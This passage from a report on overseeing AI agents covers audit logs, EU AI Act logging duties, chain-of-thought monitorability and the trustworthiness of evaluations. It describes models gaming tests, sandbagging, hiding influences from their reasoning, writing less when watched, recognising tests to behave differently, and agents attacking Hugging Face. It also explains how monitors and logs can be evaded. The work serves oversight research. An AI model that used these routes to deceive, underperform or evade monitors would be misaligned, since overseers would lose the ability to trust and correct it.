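An overseer often wants to check a general claim, such as "a person approves every external email", rather than a single log. Zhao calls a claim about an agent auditable if, unlike "our agent is safe", it specifies four things before anyone looks at the evidence: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle the claim and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict.

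Zhao allows three verdicts on a claim that every action met a policy. The claim is contradicted if the records establish that at least one action broke the policy. It is supported if each action complied and there is evidence that the records captured every action. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor has to name the missing record.

One authenticated exception is therefore enough to refute a claim, however many other records are missing. Supporting a claim is much harder because the auditor has to rule out unrecorded violations. Zhao proves this by comparing two possible histories. In the first, the agent sends two emails, both with approval, and its log lists both. In the second, it also sends a third email without approval and doesn't log it. The log is identical in both histories, so any rule that uses only the log must give them the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong for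 the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong for the first, so the verdict must be "undecidable". Signing the log or adding a hash chain doesn't help, because the signed log would also be identical.

A log can be trusted only under three conditions. First, a source that the audited party does not control must provide evidence that would reveal any unrecorded action. Second, if the policy requires approval, an independent record must show that a person approved the action with its particular details, such as the recipient and the attachment. Third, the auditor must check for missing entries separately from altered ones, because a valid signature is evidence only about the entries the auditor received.

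Zhao illustrates the method with an invented firm whose agent summarises documents and emails them. The firm's statement that a person approves every external email is too vague to check, so Zhao rewrites it: every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 complied with version 3 of a policy called P-7. Under that policy, a signed-in person must have approved a grant, meaning a permission issued by the firm's authorisation server, that names the recipient and the hash of the attachment. Three parties keep the relevant records. The agent writes its own log, the authorisation server logs grants, and the mail gateway logs deliveries. The verdict then depends on which evidence is available:

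| Evidence | Verdict | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the agent's configuration, which includes an approval step | Claim undecidable | A configuration does not show which emails the agent sent |
| All three logs agree on one email, which a person approved four seconds before delivery | This email complied | Three separately written records match |
| The agent's chat interface recorded a confirmation, but the server's complete log contains no grant | Claim contradicted | P-7 requires a grant, and a confirmation in the chat is not one |
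| The agent's log names no grant, and the server lost its log for that hour | Undecidable for this email | The lost log may have contained a grant |
| The agent's signed log lists three emails, but the gateway delivered four | Undecidable for the fourth email | The account is shared, so someone else may have sent it |

The missing grant proves a violation only because the server's log is complete for the period in question, so refuting a claim about approvals also requires one complete record. The verdict does not show that the user opposed sending the email, since the user may well have wanted to send it and clicked "confirm". That would reassure the firm but would not satisfy P-7. The rewritten claim also leaves out emails without attachments, which the original statement covered, so even a verdict of "supported" would not justify everything the firm had said.

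Zhao's proofs assume that the audited party may leave actions out of its log but never invents any. This assumption can fail, since the harness that Dai and colleagues modified added false entries. False entries probably matter little for refuting claims, because a party rarely has a reason to invent its own violations. They matter more when an auditor relies on the agent's log to show that the agent, not another user of the account, sent an email.

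A practical objection is that the standard for support is too strict. Financial auditors examine samples and tolerate small errors, but Zhao leaves out both practices. An overseer could adopt a weaker claim, for example that at least 99% of the emails had a grant. If about 300 randomly chosen emails all had one, that would support the weaker claim with 95% confidence. But even this claim requires an independent record of all the emails. The sample would have to come from the gateway's log, because a sample from the agent's log could never include an email that the agent had left out. Zhao has not tested the method on a real agent, so it is unclear how often auditors would reach "undecidable" in practice.

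### What European law requires

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying when the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, and to monitoring by the provider after the system is on the market and by the organisations that use it. The article specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in public places. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Under Article 19, providers must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months.

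These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them, citing delays in preparing technical standards among its reasons. The logging rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Many agents will fall outside the rules because an agent's high-risk status depends on its use or on the product that contains it.

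Article 12 does not specify who writes the log or whether anyone else can check it. A harness that records its own actions in an ordinary file could satisfy the wording, as long as the file covers the relevant events. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that the article does not prescribe cryptographic protection. Zhao objects that it requires recording without identifying the records that would settle a particular claim. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues instead that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough to comply where people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight.

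Technical standards may fill some of these gaps. According to Zhao, an international standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached the final draft stage by September 2026, and a European one was awaiting approval.

### Cost, privacy and trust

Sealing a log adds little overhead. Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, compared with 272 bytes for a plain log. They estimate that publishing a root for every 100 events on a low-cost blockchain would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events. A second record takes more storage. Dai and colleagues calculate that their ledger needs to be at least 1.08 times the size of the logs it checks. Their own version was 2.78 times the size because two of the harnesses rewrite the whole log at every step and the researchers kept each version. The software is small, at about 230 lines plus 15 to 26 for each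 log format. The larger expense is likely to be staff time, since someone has to keep the rules and exemptions up to date as harnesses change.

Privacy is a more serious concern. A full copy of an agent's messages and file changes may contain customer data, passwords and private correspondence, and a second copy can also leak, so Pirch and colleagues recommend selective logging and controlled access. Zhao suggests that the second record should contain only the fields the decision rule needs. In the email example, the gateway could keep the recipient and the hash of the attachment and discard the attachment itself. An auditor could still check that the approved file and the delivered file were the same.

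Bindschaedler and colleagues go further and encrypt the content of each event with its own key. If an auditor is investigating three events out of a thousand, the operator can hand over three keys without revealing anything about the other 997. This works as long as the operator cooperates. Someone who obtains the key for a whole batch, for example through a court order, can read everything in it. Keeping less data also limits what auditors can later learn from the log. If the gateway stores only hashes, nobody can use its log to find out whether an attachment contained personal information.

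The remaining objection is that a second record only moves the problem, because the overseer now has to trust whoever runs it. An operator who controls the ledger could rewrite it to match a false log. Lodging its hashes elsewhere makes later rewriting detectable, but every way of doing so depends on something else, as Bindschaedler and colleagues' comparison shows:

| Where the hashes go | What an outsider has to trust |
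| --- | --- |
| Nowhere outside the operator's systems | The operator |
| A digest signed by the operator | The signing key |
| A transparency log, which is a public append-only list | Whoever runs that log |
| A timestamping authority | The authority |
| A public blockchain | That the blockchain remains available |

The paper concludes that two organisations that already agree on a trusted auditor may be better off with a transparency log or a timestamping authority, and that a blockchain is worth the expense mainly when they have no such agreement. None of these options helps if the operator's ledger was false from the start.

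A log can be easier to trust when someone other than the operator holds a copy. The company that provides the model usually keeps its own record of every call. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls from the GPT-5.5 runs and found that each matched their ledger byte for byte. Comparing either copy with the harness's logs gave the same findings. The provider's copy covers only the model's messages, so the record of exit codes and file changes still depends on the operator's honesty. The copy is also much weaker evidence when an AI developer runs its own agents on its own model, because the same company then writes the log, the ledger and the provider's copy. An outsider would need a record from someone the company does not control, such as a customer whose servers logged the agent's requests.

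## When written reasoning can be trusted

A complete, unaltered log shows what an agent wrote before it acted, but not whether that text reflects the computation behind the action. This matters because the chain-of-thought may contain information that no other record does. If the agent in the repair case weakens the test, the file changes show the edit, but probably only the chain-of-thought would show whether the agent misunderstood the test or weakened it to make the failure disappear.

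Reading an agent's written reasoning has worked well in some cases. OpenAI had agents complete partly written programs so that all the tests would pass, and gave their reasoning, actions and final outputs to a monitor, another model that looks for misconduct. The monitor was very good at flagging attempts to subvert the tests. Researchers have since found conditions in which this kind of monitoring fails, and some of the newest models seem closer to meeting those conditions than earlier models.

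### Legibility, faithfulness, necessity and monitorability

Legibility is how easily a reader can follow the text. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that writes in French for a monitor that knows no French. The text may contain all the information, but this monitor can't use it.

Faithfulness is the degree to which written reasoning reflects the computation that produced the answer. Suppose a question includes a hint that the answer is D, and the model picks D because of the hint. If it then writes a clear derivation of D that doesn't mention the hint, the reasoning is legible but unfaithful.

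Written reasoning is necessary when the model could not have reached the answer without it. A model can add two small numbers immediately, but it may have to write out intermediate steps to solve a hard competition problem.

Monitorability is how accurately a monitor can predict a stated property of an agent's actions, such as whether the agent cheated. It depends on the monitor as well as the text, and it doesn't require the text to be completely faithful. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026), a later post by the same researchers, describes an agent that leaves the step 2 × 2 = 4 out of its written work while doing long multiplication. A monitor that knows the multiplication table can still follow the computation.

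The researchers therefore measure monitorability rather than faithfulness, which they consider too strict a standard and perhaps impossible to measure. This makes sense for an overseer with a specific question, such as whether the agent tampered with a test. It is less helpful to an overseer who hopes the reasoning will reveal a problem nobody has thought to ask about.

### Where the signal can break

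*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes monitoring as a chain of five conditions and proposes what AI developers could report about each.

| Condition | How it can fail | What a developer could report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The reasoning exists, and the model needs it for complex work | The model does more of its reasoning internally | Outside experts' access to the raw reasoning and to details of the model's design |
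| People can read it | It drifts away from ordinary language | A legibility score from 0 to 4 |
| It is faithful | It justifies an answer the model had already settled on | Scores on several kinds of faithfulness test |
| The monitor catches harmful behaviour | The monitor is weak, or excuses in the text mislead it | The share of harmful behaviour that the monitor misses |
| It adds something to the record of actions | The actions alone reveal as much | Detection rates with and without the reasoning |

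The order of the conditions helps with diagnosis. If a model stops writing down its reasoning, the later indicators will also look bad, so the earliest failure shows where to start. The first condition has two parts because a model can keep producing fluent reasoning while depending on it less. Davies and Bearman cite press reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, has a design that allows this, but OpenAI has not confirmed the reports. The fourth condition assumes that the monitor is running, which it was not when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face.

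Faithfulness needs several tests because it can fail in different ways. A model may settle on an answer before writing a justification for it, so experimenters can check whether the text mentions factors shown to have influenced the answer. A model may also need the extra computation that writing allows, even though the words don't describe that computation. Experimenters can help detect this by altering the text and seeing whether performance drops. Finally, the exact wording may carry information that a reader can't see. Experimenters can test for this by rewording the text without changing its meaning, since a drop in performance would suggest that the original wording carried such information.

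Davies and Bearman also examined what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026. They rated all three as partial on the first four conditions and full on the fifth. But the companies use different tasks and measures, and mostly evaluate their own models, so an outsider can't use these reports to rank the companies.

### Calibrating the signal by intervention

Nobody can check a model's written reasoning directly against its true reasoning, but an experimenter can change one part of a prompt and measure how the answers change. If adding a hint makes the model choose the hinted answer more often, the hint must have influenced some of those answers. Faithful reasoning should then mention the hint at least as often as the hint changed the answer.

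Guan and colleagues turned this idea into a score, and *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) derives it again and states its assumptions. The model is run many times with the hint and many times without it. The share of runs that end in the hinted answer is $p_{11}$ with the hint and $p_{01}$ without it. The second subscript indicates that the model reasons in writing before it answers.

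Without the hint, the model still gives that answer in a share $p_{01}$ of runs, by chance or for other reasons. Assume that adding the hint doesn't make those other routes more common. Then at most $p_{01}$ of the runs with the hint reach the answer uninfluenced, so the hint must have influenced at least $p_{11} - p_{01}$ of them. The runs that end in the hinted answer make up a share $p_{11}$ of the total, so among those runs the smallest possible share that the hint influenced is

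$$R = \frac{p_{11} - p_{01}}{p_{11}}$$

or zero if the hint made the answer less common. Epidemiologists call the same quantity the excess fraction. If $m$ is the share of those runs in which the reasoning presents the hint as an influence, the score is

$$M_0 = \min\left(1, \frac{m}{R}\right)$$

For example, suppose the model picks the hinted answer in 60% of runs with the hint and 45% without it, and its reasoning mentions the hint's influence in 5% of the runs that end in that answer:

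$$R = \frac{0.60 - 0.45}{0.60} = 0.25, \qquad M_0 = \frac{0.05}{0.25} = 0.20$$

Out of 1,000 runs with the hint, 600 end in the hinted answer, and the hint influenced at least 150 of those. The reasoning acknowledges the hint in 30, so it accounts for at most a fifth of the influence. If the reasoning reported every influence, at least 25% of the 600 runs would mention the hint, but only 5% do. This gap is a kind of residual for the whole set of runs. The experiment can't show which answers the hint influenced, so it can't show that any particular piece of reasoning left that influence out.

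A score of 1 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because $R$ is only a minimum for the share of hinted answers that the hint caused. In an example from Guan and colleagues, a model guesses on a question with four options, so without a hint it picks the hinted option 25% of the time. With the hint, it follows the hint in 80% of runs and guesses in the rest, so it picks the hinted option 85% of the time. The formula gives $R$ = 71%, but the hint caused 94% of the hinted answers. The model could fail to mention the hint in a quarter of the answers the hint caused and still score 1. This can't happen if the model never gives the hinted answer without the hint, so open-ended questions make better tests than multiple choice.

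A reasonable objection is that an influence can be too slight to mention. Even a careful person might not list a detail that tipped a very close decision among their reasons. Bürger and colleagues partly accept this. They ignore effects of 8 percentage points or less, but assume that reasoning should mention any input with a substantial, systematic effect as a key factor.

A model could also get a perfect score on $M_0$ by naming every input as an influence. Guan and colleagues guard against this by multiplying the monitor's detection rate by the share of negative cases it correctly leaves unflagged. A monitor that flags every case then scores 0, and one that guesses at random scores 0.25. Bürger and colleagues leave out the second factor because an intervention rarely proves that an input had no influence.

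Small effects can also create false results. With 30 runs in each condition, a hint that does nothing will appear to have a positive effect about half the time. OpenAI's score for detecting deliberate underperformance fell late in one training run, apparently because the model had almost stopped underperforming and most of the remaining "effects" were noise. OpenAI's researchers now use 60% of the runs to decide whether an effect is real and the other 40% to calculate the score. With this correction, the late results no longer count as reliable enough to report.

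### What OpenAI's evaluations found

Interventions are one of three kinds of evaluation in Guan and colleagues' suite. The second kind uses problems with only a few known solution methods. One example is a physics problem about finding the speed of a muon that travels 1,000 metres before it decays. Experts listed three ways to solve it, all of which use relativity, so if the model gets the answer right, its reasoning should show one of them. The third kind checks a property of the outcome. If a coding task is impossible but the tests pass, the model must have cheated, and the monitor should be able to tell.

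Most of the models tested, which date from 2025 or earlier, were fairly but not perfectly monitorable. Monitors that read only the reasoning did much better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers, and those that saw everything generally did best. Longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor, so a developer can run a smaller model for longer to match a larger model's performance while being better able to monitor it, although this uses more computing power. Asking the model follow-up questions, and giving the monitor the reasoning behind the model's replies, also helped in preliminary tests.

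The researchers worried that reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results, might gradually make reasoning less informative. In two large training runs, for o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max, monitorability rose early and then stayed roughly level, apart from a noticeable dip in the second run. These results are encouraging, but two runs from one company can't establish a general rule. The monitors were also OpenAI models, so they may have been unusually good at interpreting OpenAI's models.

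To test whether the suite could detect real damage, the researchers also trained models with rewards for less informative reasoning. The average score fell sharply when the rewards applied generally, but only one of 13 evaluations showed a drop when they discouraged the model from discussing three specific topics. A steady average can therefore hide a narrow loss, possibly in the topic that matters to the overseer.

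Monitors did worst on tasks that an agent could not complete because information was missing or its tools had failed. The agent could misbehave on these tasks just by claiming to have done the work, which probably takes no reasoning.

### Does necessary reasoning have to be monitorable?

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token takes one pass through its network. Each pass can do only a limited amount of computation, so when a problem needs more, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. A monitor can presumably read them too. However, if the model could have answered without writing anything, the text may be only a rationalisation.

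Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) made this argument in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. According to Bürger and colleagues, Emmons and colleagues pointed out that monitoring had previously failed on tasks that models could do without reasoning. In their own experiments, where the models needed to reason, monitoring was perfect or nearly perfect.

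Bürger and colleagues object that a model may need its written reasoning to reach the answer but not for what the monitor is trying to detect. They distinguish four levels of necessity, illustrated here with a model that diagnoses a patient while a monitor tries to tell whether the patient's age affected the diagnosis.

| Level | What the model needs written reasoning for | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
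| 0 | Possibly nothing | The diagnosis is easy enough to make at once |
| 1 | Reaching the answer | The model has to convert laboratory values first, but can then allow for age in a single pass |
| 2 | Processing the property that the monitor looks for | Age subtly biases the reasoning as it goes along, and can't affect the answer separately |
| 3 | Processing that property over many consecutive passes devoted mainly to it | The model has to work out at length what the patient's age implies |

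The researchers tested the first three levels on tasks with many possible answers, so that guessing would rarely succeed. In one task, the model Qwen3-8B had to choose among ten thyroid conditions using up to 22 facts about a patient. The researchers deleted one fact at a time, sampled at least 1,000 pieces of reasoning per condition for the cases they scored, and had a judge model decide whether each piece used that fact. They counted the reasoning as necessary only if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis when it had to answer immediately.

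Among the correct diagnoses that required reasoning, the patient's sex influenced at least 19%, and a clinical entry labelled "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The reasoning almost never acknowledged either influence. The reasoning can't be rationalisation, because the model didn't have the correct answer before it started writing.

Most of the influence of these facts seems to have worked through the reasoning without appearing in its text, which puts these failures at level 2. The researchers tested whether the facts instead affected the answer only at the end, after the reasoning. They took reasoning that the model had written without the fact, cut it off at the point where the answer had settled, and then added the fact to the prompt. The answers shifted by only 7% of the full effect for the patient's sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry.

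The judge model's labels seem sound, since they agreed with the researchers' own in 93% to 95% of cases. A more serious limitation is that the experiments used harmless tasks and fairly small models, with at most 31 billion parameters. They show that necessary reasoning can leave out an influence, but not how often a frontier model would leave out a plan to do harm.

Part of the original argument still holds. Bürger and colleagues expect reasoning to be monitorable at level 3 if the model has to think about the monitored property for long enough. They think Emmons and colleagues' experiments were very probably at that level, which would explain why the two sets of results differ. They make exceptions for models whose reasoning is under direct training pressure, models with strong control over their reasoning, and models whose reasoning nobody can read.

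A test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) supports this. OpenAI asked Astra to secretly solve hard mathematics problems during coding tasks. The problems normally took 1,000 to 32,000 tokens to solve. Astra solved some of them, but a monitor that could see both its reasoning and its actions always detected the hidden work.

Reasoning that shows no sign of misconduct is better evidence of good behavior when the misconduct would have required more thought. In the repair case, deleting one line of the test takes almost no thought, so reasoning that doesn't mention it should give an overseer little reassurance. If the agent would have had to plan a deception over many steps, the absence of that planning is much better evidence that it didn't deceive.

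### Accidental grading of reasoning

Reinforcement learning depends on graders, often other models, that score each attempt. If a grader can see the chain-of-thought and penalizes troubling passages, the model may learn to stop writing them without changing what it does. Developers therefore generally try to hide the reasoning from graders, but both OpenAI and Anthropic have accidentally exposed it.

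At OpenAI, graders that could see the reasoning scored 1.5% of the training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that OpenAI had shown an early draft, describes the company's investigation in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. OpenAI found that access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and that the monitorability score stayed fairly constant over the affected training. It repeated the training for a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and again saw no change.

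Redwood Research judged that this evidence removed about 80% of the concern that the accident had raised. The remaining concern is narrow damage. Suppose the model wrote that it wanted power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, or 15 in every million attempts across all of training, and the graders penalised only those. The model might learn not to write such things, with little change in the graders' average scores or the monitorability score. Guan and colleagues' experiment with three discouraged topics makes this scenario easier to believe.

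The scale of training makes a weak effect harder to dismiss. Redwood Research estimates that the comparison of graders could have missed an influence on 1% of scores. If training involved ten trillion tokens, as the reviewer guesses, 1% of the affected share would be 1.5 billion tokens. That may be more than almost any published research has used to study how quickly training damages monitorability.

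OpenAI answered this with its own experiments, all but one of which put more samples under pressure than the accident had. The pressure did not substantially change the features of reasoning that the researchers examined, such as how confident it sounded. Redwood Research found this convincing for those features but not for rare admissions of bad intent, and put the chance that the accident had suppressed such admissions at perhaps 3%. It also said the published evidence would not persuade a reader who suspected OpenAI of reporting selectively.

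The share was larger at Anthropic. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed the reasoning to the reward system in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had exposed the reasoning in less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's episodes, mostly near the end of training. Opus 4's reasoning was also exposed, apparently because priorities within the company were unclear.

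Redwood Research is more concerned about Anthropic's procedures than about the likely damage. It estimates that noticing the error that affected 8% of episodes would have taken a few hours of work. That seems plausible, because an auditor who inspected 100 random episodes would have had about a 1 in 4,000 chance of missing every affected one. The same audit would have had less than a 1% chance of finding the earlier, smaller error. To detect that one, Redwood Research suggests an automated intervention test that alters the reasoning in a sample of episodes, leaves everything else alone, and checks whether the reward changes.

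Accidents like these may not be the main threat. Redwood Research thinks that pressure on a model's final answers can spill over into its reasoning, and that models trained on the output of earlier models can inherit their habits. A common penalty that keeps a model's text close to what it would have written before training may also make its reasoning unfaithful. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared two training runs in which models learned to cheat on coding tasks. The reasoning was faithful in the run without the penalty and unfaithful in the run with it. Because there was only one run of each kind, the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

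### The position in late 2026

All three leading developers now report that their newest models' reasoning has become harder to monitor in some respect. The information on Anthropic and Google DeepMind comes from an audit by Davies and Bearman that ends in mid-October 2026.

| Model | Monitorability | Ability to control its own reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | Substantially lower than in earlier models | Substantially higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's |
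| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic raises concerns similar to OpenAI's | Slightly higher than Mythos Preview's, with the most effective prompt |
| Gemini 4 Argon | "More challenging" than in past models, though the reasoning is still legible and informative | No higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro's for reasoning of the same length |

Anthropic covers its Mythos and Fable models in joint system cards, and its concerns are mainly about Mythos, the more powerful of the two. Its audits consistently find some unfaithful reasoning, although by its own measurements the more powerful models do better.

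OpenAI gives the most detail, reporting that Astra's reasoning is shorter than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and more often empty or nearly so. This accounts for most of the decline, and in several evaluations, but not all, the gap largely closes when the two models' reasoning is equally long. When a prompt included a patient's own opinion about the diagnosis, Astra's answers shifted towards that opinion while its reasoning gave reasons that seemed independent of it.

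The decline is consistent with the argument from necessity, because Astra can do much more without written reasoning. UK AISI tested it on competition mathematics with no written reasoning allowed, and estimated that it solves half of the problems that take a person 30.9 minutes. The equivalent figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 3.6 minutes. The institute warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. But if the estimate is even roughly right, many tasks that once required written reasoning no longer do, and Astra could carry out misconduct of similar difficulty without leaving any trace in the text.

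The other worry is that models may be able to control what they write in their reasoning. OpenAI told its models to follow certain rules when reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. When the reasoning was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%. An overseer can therefore no longer assume that a model is unable to keep something out of its reasoning, although this control is harmless in itself and a model that has it may never use it to mislead anyone.

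In one test, Astra wrote less reasoning when told that a monitor would read it, and a monitor given only the reasoning then missed some violations. A monitor that was also given the actions missed none. Deliberate underperformance is harder to catch because the actions may look like honest mistakes. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably detect Astra covertly underperforming. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, so it shows what Astra can do but not how likely it is to do so without being told.

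Monitors that see only actions do better with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of this improvement is real, because Astra's final answers more often acknowledge what influenced them. But in one evaluation, Astra scored better only because it was worse at hiding a leak of confidential figures.

OpenAI released Astra anyway, arguing that it respects safety and security restrictions more often than its predecessor. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on evaluations that the model may recognise as tests. The company says it will not accept further declines beyond some limit without new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations.

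### Reading a model's internal activity

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that developers need ways to audit models without relying on the chain-of-thought. One option is to read a model's activations, the numbers its network computes between input and output. Researchers can train a tool to recognise patterns in them or translate them into words.

In engineering terms, such a readout is a second instrument on the same computation. It doesn't depend on what the model writes, so it could be useful where the written reasoning is short or misleading. For example, OpenAI found that Astra often described a way around a coding restriction as an ordinary reorganisation of the code. If a readout indicated that the model was treating the change as a workaround, the mismatch would be a residual and a reason for the overseer to examine the code.

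However, researchers have to learn the relation between activations and text from examples, whereas the relation between a log and a list of changed files holds by construction. The learned relation may be wrong for a new model or an unfamiliar task, just as the learned monitor raised alarms on 75% of healthy runs after a change of model. A readout of activations therefore needs calibration too. The same interventions would work, since Guan and colleagues' evaluations can score any evidence a monitor receives, including activations.

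Written reasoning and readouts of a model's internal activity can also fail together. Redwood Research warns that training a model against either one makes it less reliable as evidence. If a developer used both to grade a model during training, the two signals might agree because the model had learned to satisfy both.

OpenAI is investigating monitors that read a model's activations as an alternative to reading its chain-of-thought, but it acknowledges real uncertainty about whether this and its other efforts will preserve confidence in monitoring as models become more capable. An overseer can still treat a worrying readout from an activation monitor as a reason to inspect a run, but shouldn't approve a run because its readout looks normal. When the readout and the written reasoning disagree, the overseer has to check the agent's actions to find out which is wrong.

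## When an evaluation result can be trusted

OpenAI's case for releasing GPT-6 Astra, despite its less informative reasoning, rests on evaluations of how the model behaves. Overseers use a model's behaviour in evaluations to predict its behaviour in real use. According to the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), this works only if the simulated scenarios seem realistic enough to the model for its behaviour in them to indicate what it would do in similar real situations.

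An evaluation result can fail to predict how a model behaves outside the test because the test material has leaked, the grader scores the wrong thing, the model deliberately does worse than it could, or the model recognises the test and behaves differently.

### Leaked answers, faulty graders and hidden ability

A test is contaminated if the model has already seen its questions or answers, usually in training. That is why UK AISI qualified its estimate of how much mathematics Astra can do without written reasoning. An agent with a web browser can also find answers during the test. BrowseComp measures how well models find obscure information online, and some of its answers have leaked into academic papers, blog posts and public code repositories. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model worked out which benchmark it was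 taking and decrypted the answers.

Contamination doesn't always change a score much. When an improved search found three more unintended solutions, Anthropic marked them wrong, and Opus 4.6's best single-agent score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%. In a multi-agent version, the search found 11 such solutions. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those problems, and the agents still solved eight.

A faulty grader can make a score too high or too low. One benchmark expected models to refuse to change a basic economy flight because the airline didn't allow changes. *Surprises hidden in the Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* (dave.engineer, 2025) recounts that Claude Opus 4.5 upgraded the cabin first and then changed the flights, which the benchmark counted as a failure. Whether the grader was wrong depends on the purpose of the airline's policy. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, thezvi quotes Anthropic calling the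 behaviour "loophole exploitation" in one document and "creative problem solving" in another. The model stopped doing this when the instructions made clear that no way of changing the flight was acceptable.

However, evaluators can be too quick to blame the grader. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes testing Claude Fable 5.2 on honeypots, which are tasks with a planted opportunity to cheat. The model's explanations were so convincing that the flagged runs looked like grader bugs, but closer inspection showed that the model had misdescribed the numbers in its own code.

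Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is mainly a problem for tests of dangerous abilities, where a low score may help justify a release. A model that solves a hard problem without a leaked answer has the ability, but one that fails may be either unable or unwilling. *Plan B for Alignment* (Brazilek and Ornament, 2026) cites recent results in which models did worse on evaluations that seemed to be about safety than on those that seemed to be about capability.

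The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Anthropic's monitoring found no sandbagging by the model. It also ranks Mythos 5.1 among the company's most capable models at controlling their written reasoning and completing covert side tasks without detection. The monitoring result is therefore reassuring about crude sandbagging, but much less so about sandbagging that the model takes care to hide.

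### What recognition costs

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Its cost is easiest to see with a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable a result is under two hypotheses. Suppose a safe model passes a test 99% of the time and an unsafe one 10% of the time. Then

$$\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{safe})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{unsafe})} = \frac{0.99}{0.10} = 9.9$$

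so a pass favours safety by about 10 to 1. An overseer who started at 50% would now be 91% confident that the model is safe.

Now suppose the unsafe model recognises the test 80% of the time and always behaves well when it does. In the other 20% of cases, it still passes one time in ten. Its pass rate becomes

$$0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.82$$

and the ratio falls to 0.99/0.82, or about 1.2. The same pass now moves the overseer from 50% to only 55%.

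| How often the unsafe model recognises the test | How often it passes | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Confidence in safety after a pass, starting from 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 10% | 9.9 | 91% |
| 10% | 19% | 5.2 | 84% |
| 40% | 46% | 2.2 | 68% |
| 80% | 82% | 1.2 | 55% |
| Always | 100% | 1.0 | 50% |

The ratio roughly halves when recognition rises from 0% to 10%. Making the test stricter hardly helps. If the unsafe model failed every time it didn't recognise the test, it would still pass 80% of the time, and the ratio would be 1.24.

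When an unsafe model can recognize tests, a failure keeps more of its value as evidence than a pass does. If the unsafe model never recognizes the test, it fails 90% of the time and a safe model fails 1% of the time, so a failure favours the model being unsafe by 90 to 1. If the unsafe model recognizes the test 80% of the time, and passes whenever it does, the ratio is still 18 to 1. This assumes that safe models rarely fail, which isn't always true when they think a test is only a game.

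### Why repeating the test does not repair it

If the unsafe model had an independent 80% chance of recognising the test on each run, repeating the test would add evidence slowly. Ten passes in a row would favour safety by about 6.6 to 1, less than a single pass on the original test would.

A test contains the same clues every time, so a model that recognises it once will probably do so again. Suppose there is an 80% chance that an unsafe model recognises the test on every run. It then passes ten runs in a row about 80% of the time. A safe model does so 90% of the time, because it occasionally fails by chance. Ten passes in a row are therefore only about 1.1 times as likely from the safe model as from the unsafe one, and under these assumptions no number of passes can raise that ratio above 1.25.

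Repeating an evaluation helps catch a model that misbehaves at random. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the attack that OpenAI's agents had carried out on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. None of the eight production models it tested attacked, but a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit flawed grading did so in 38% of runs. At that rate, the chance of the variant completing ten independent runs without attacking is less than 1%. Ten clean runs are therefore good evidence that a model isn't like the variant, but they do little to rule out a model that behaves well because it recognises the simulation.

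*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the argument formally. A model's behaviour may depend on anything that correlates with testing, such as regularities in the prompts or a lack of the usual noise in conversations, even if the model can't identify the test with certainty. In some cases this dependence is just fragility, as when a model has overfitted to the style of test questions. In others the model pursues different objectives in different contexts, and then no finite set of tests can distinguish it from a model that behaves well everywhere. This resembles the sensor errors that satisfy every parity relation, where faulty and working sensors can produce the same readings. The result shows that testing can't rule out such a model, but it gives no reason to think that any particular model is of this kind.

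### How often models recognise tests

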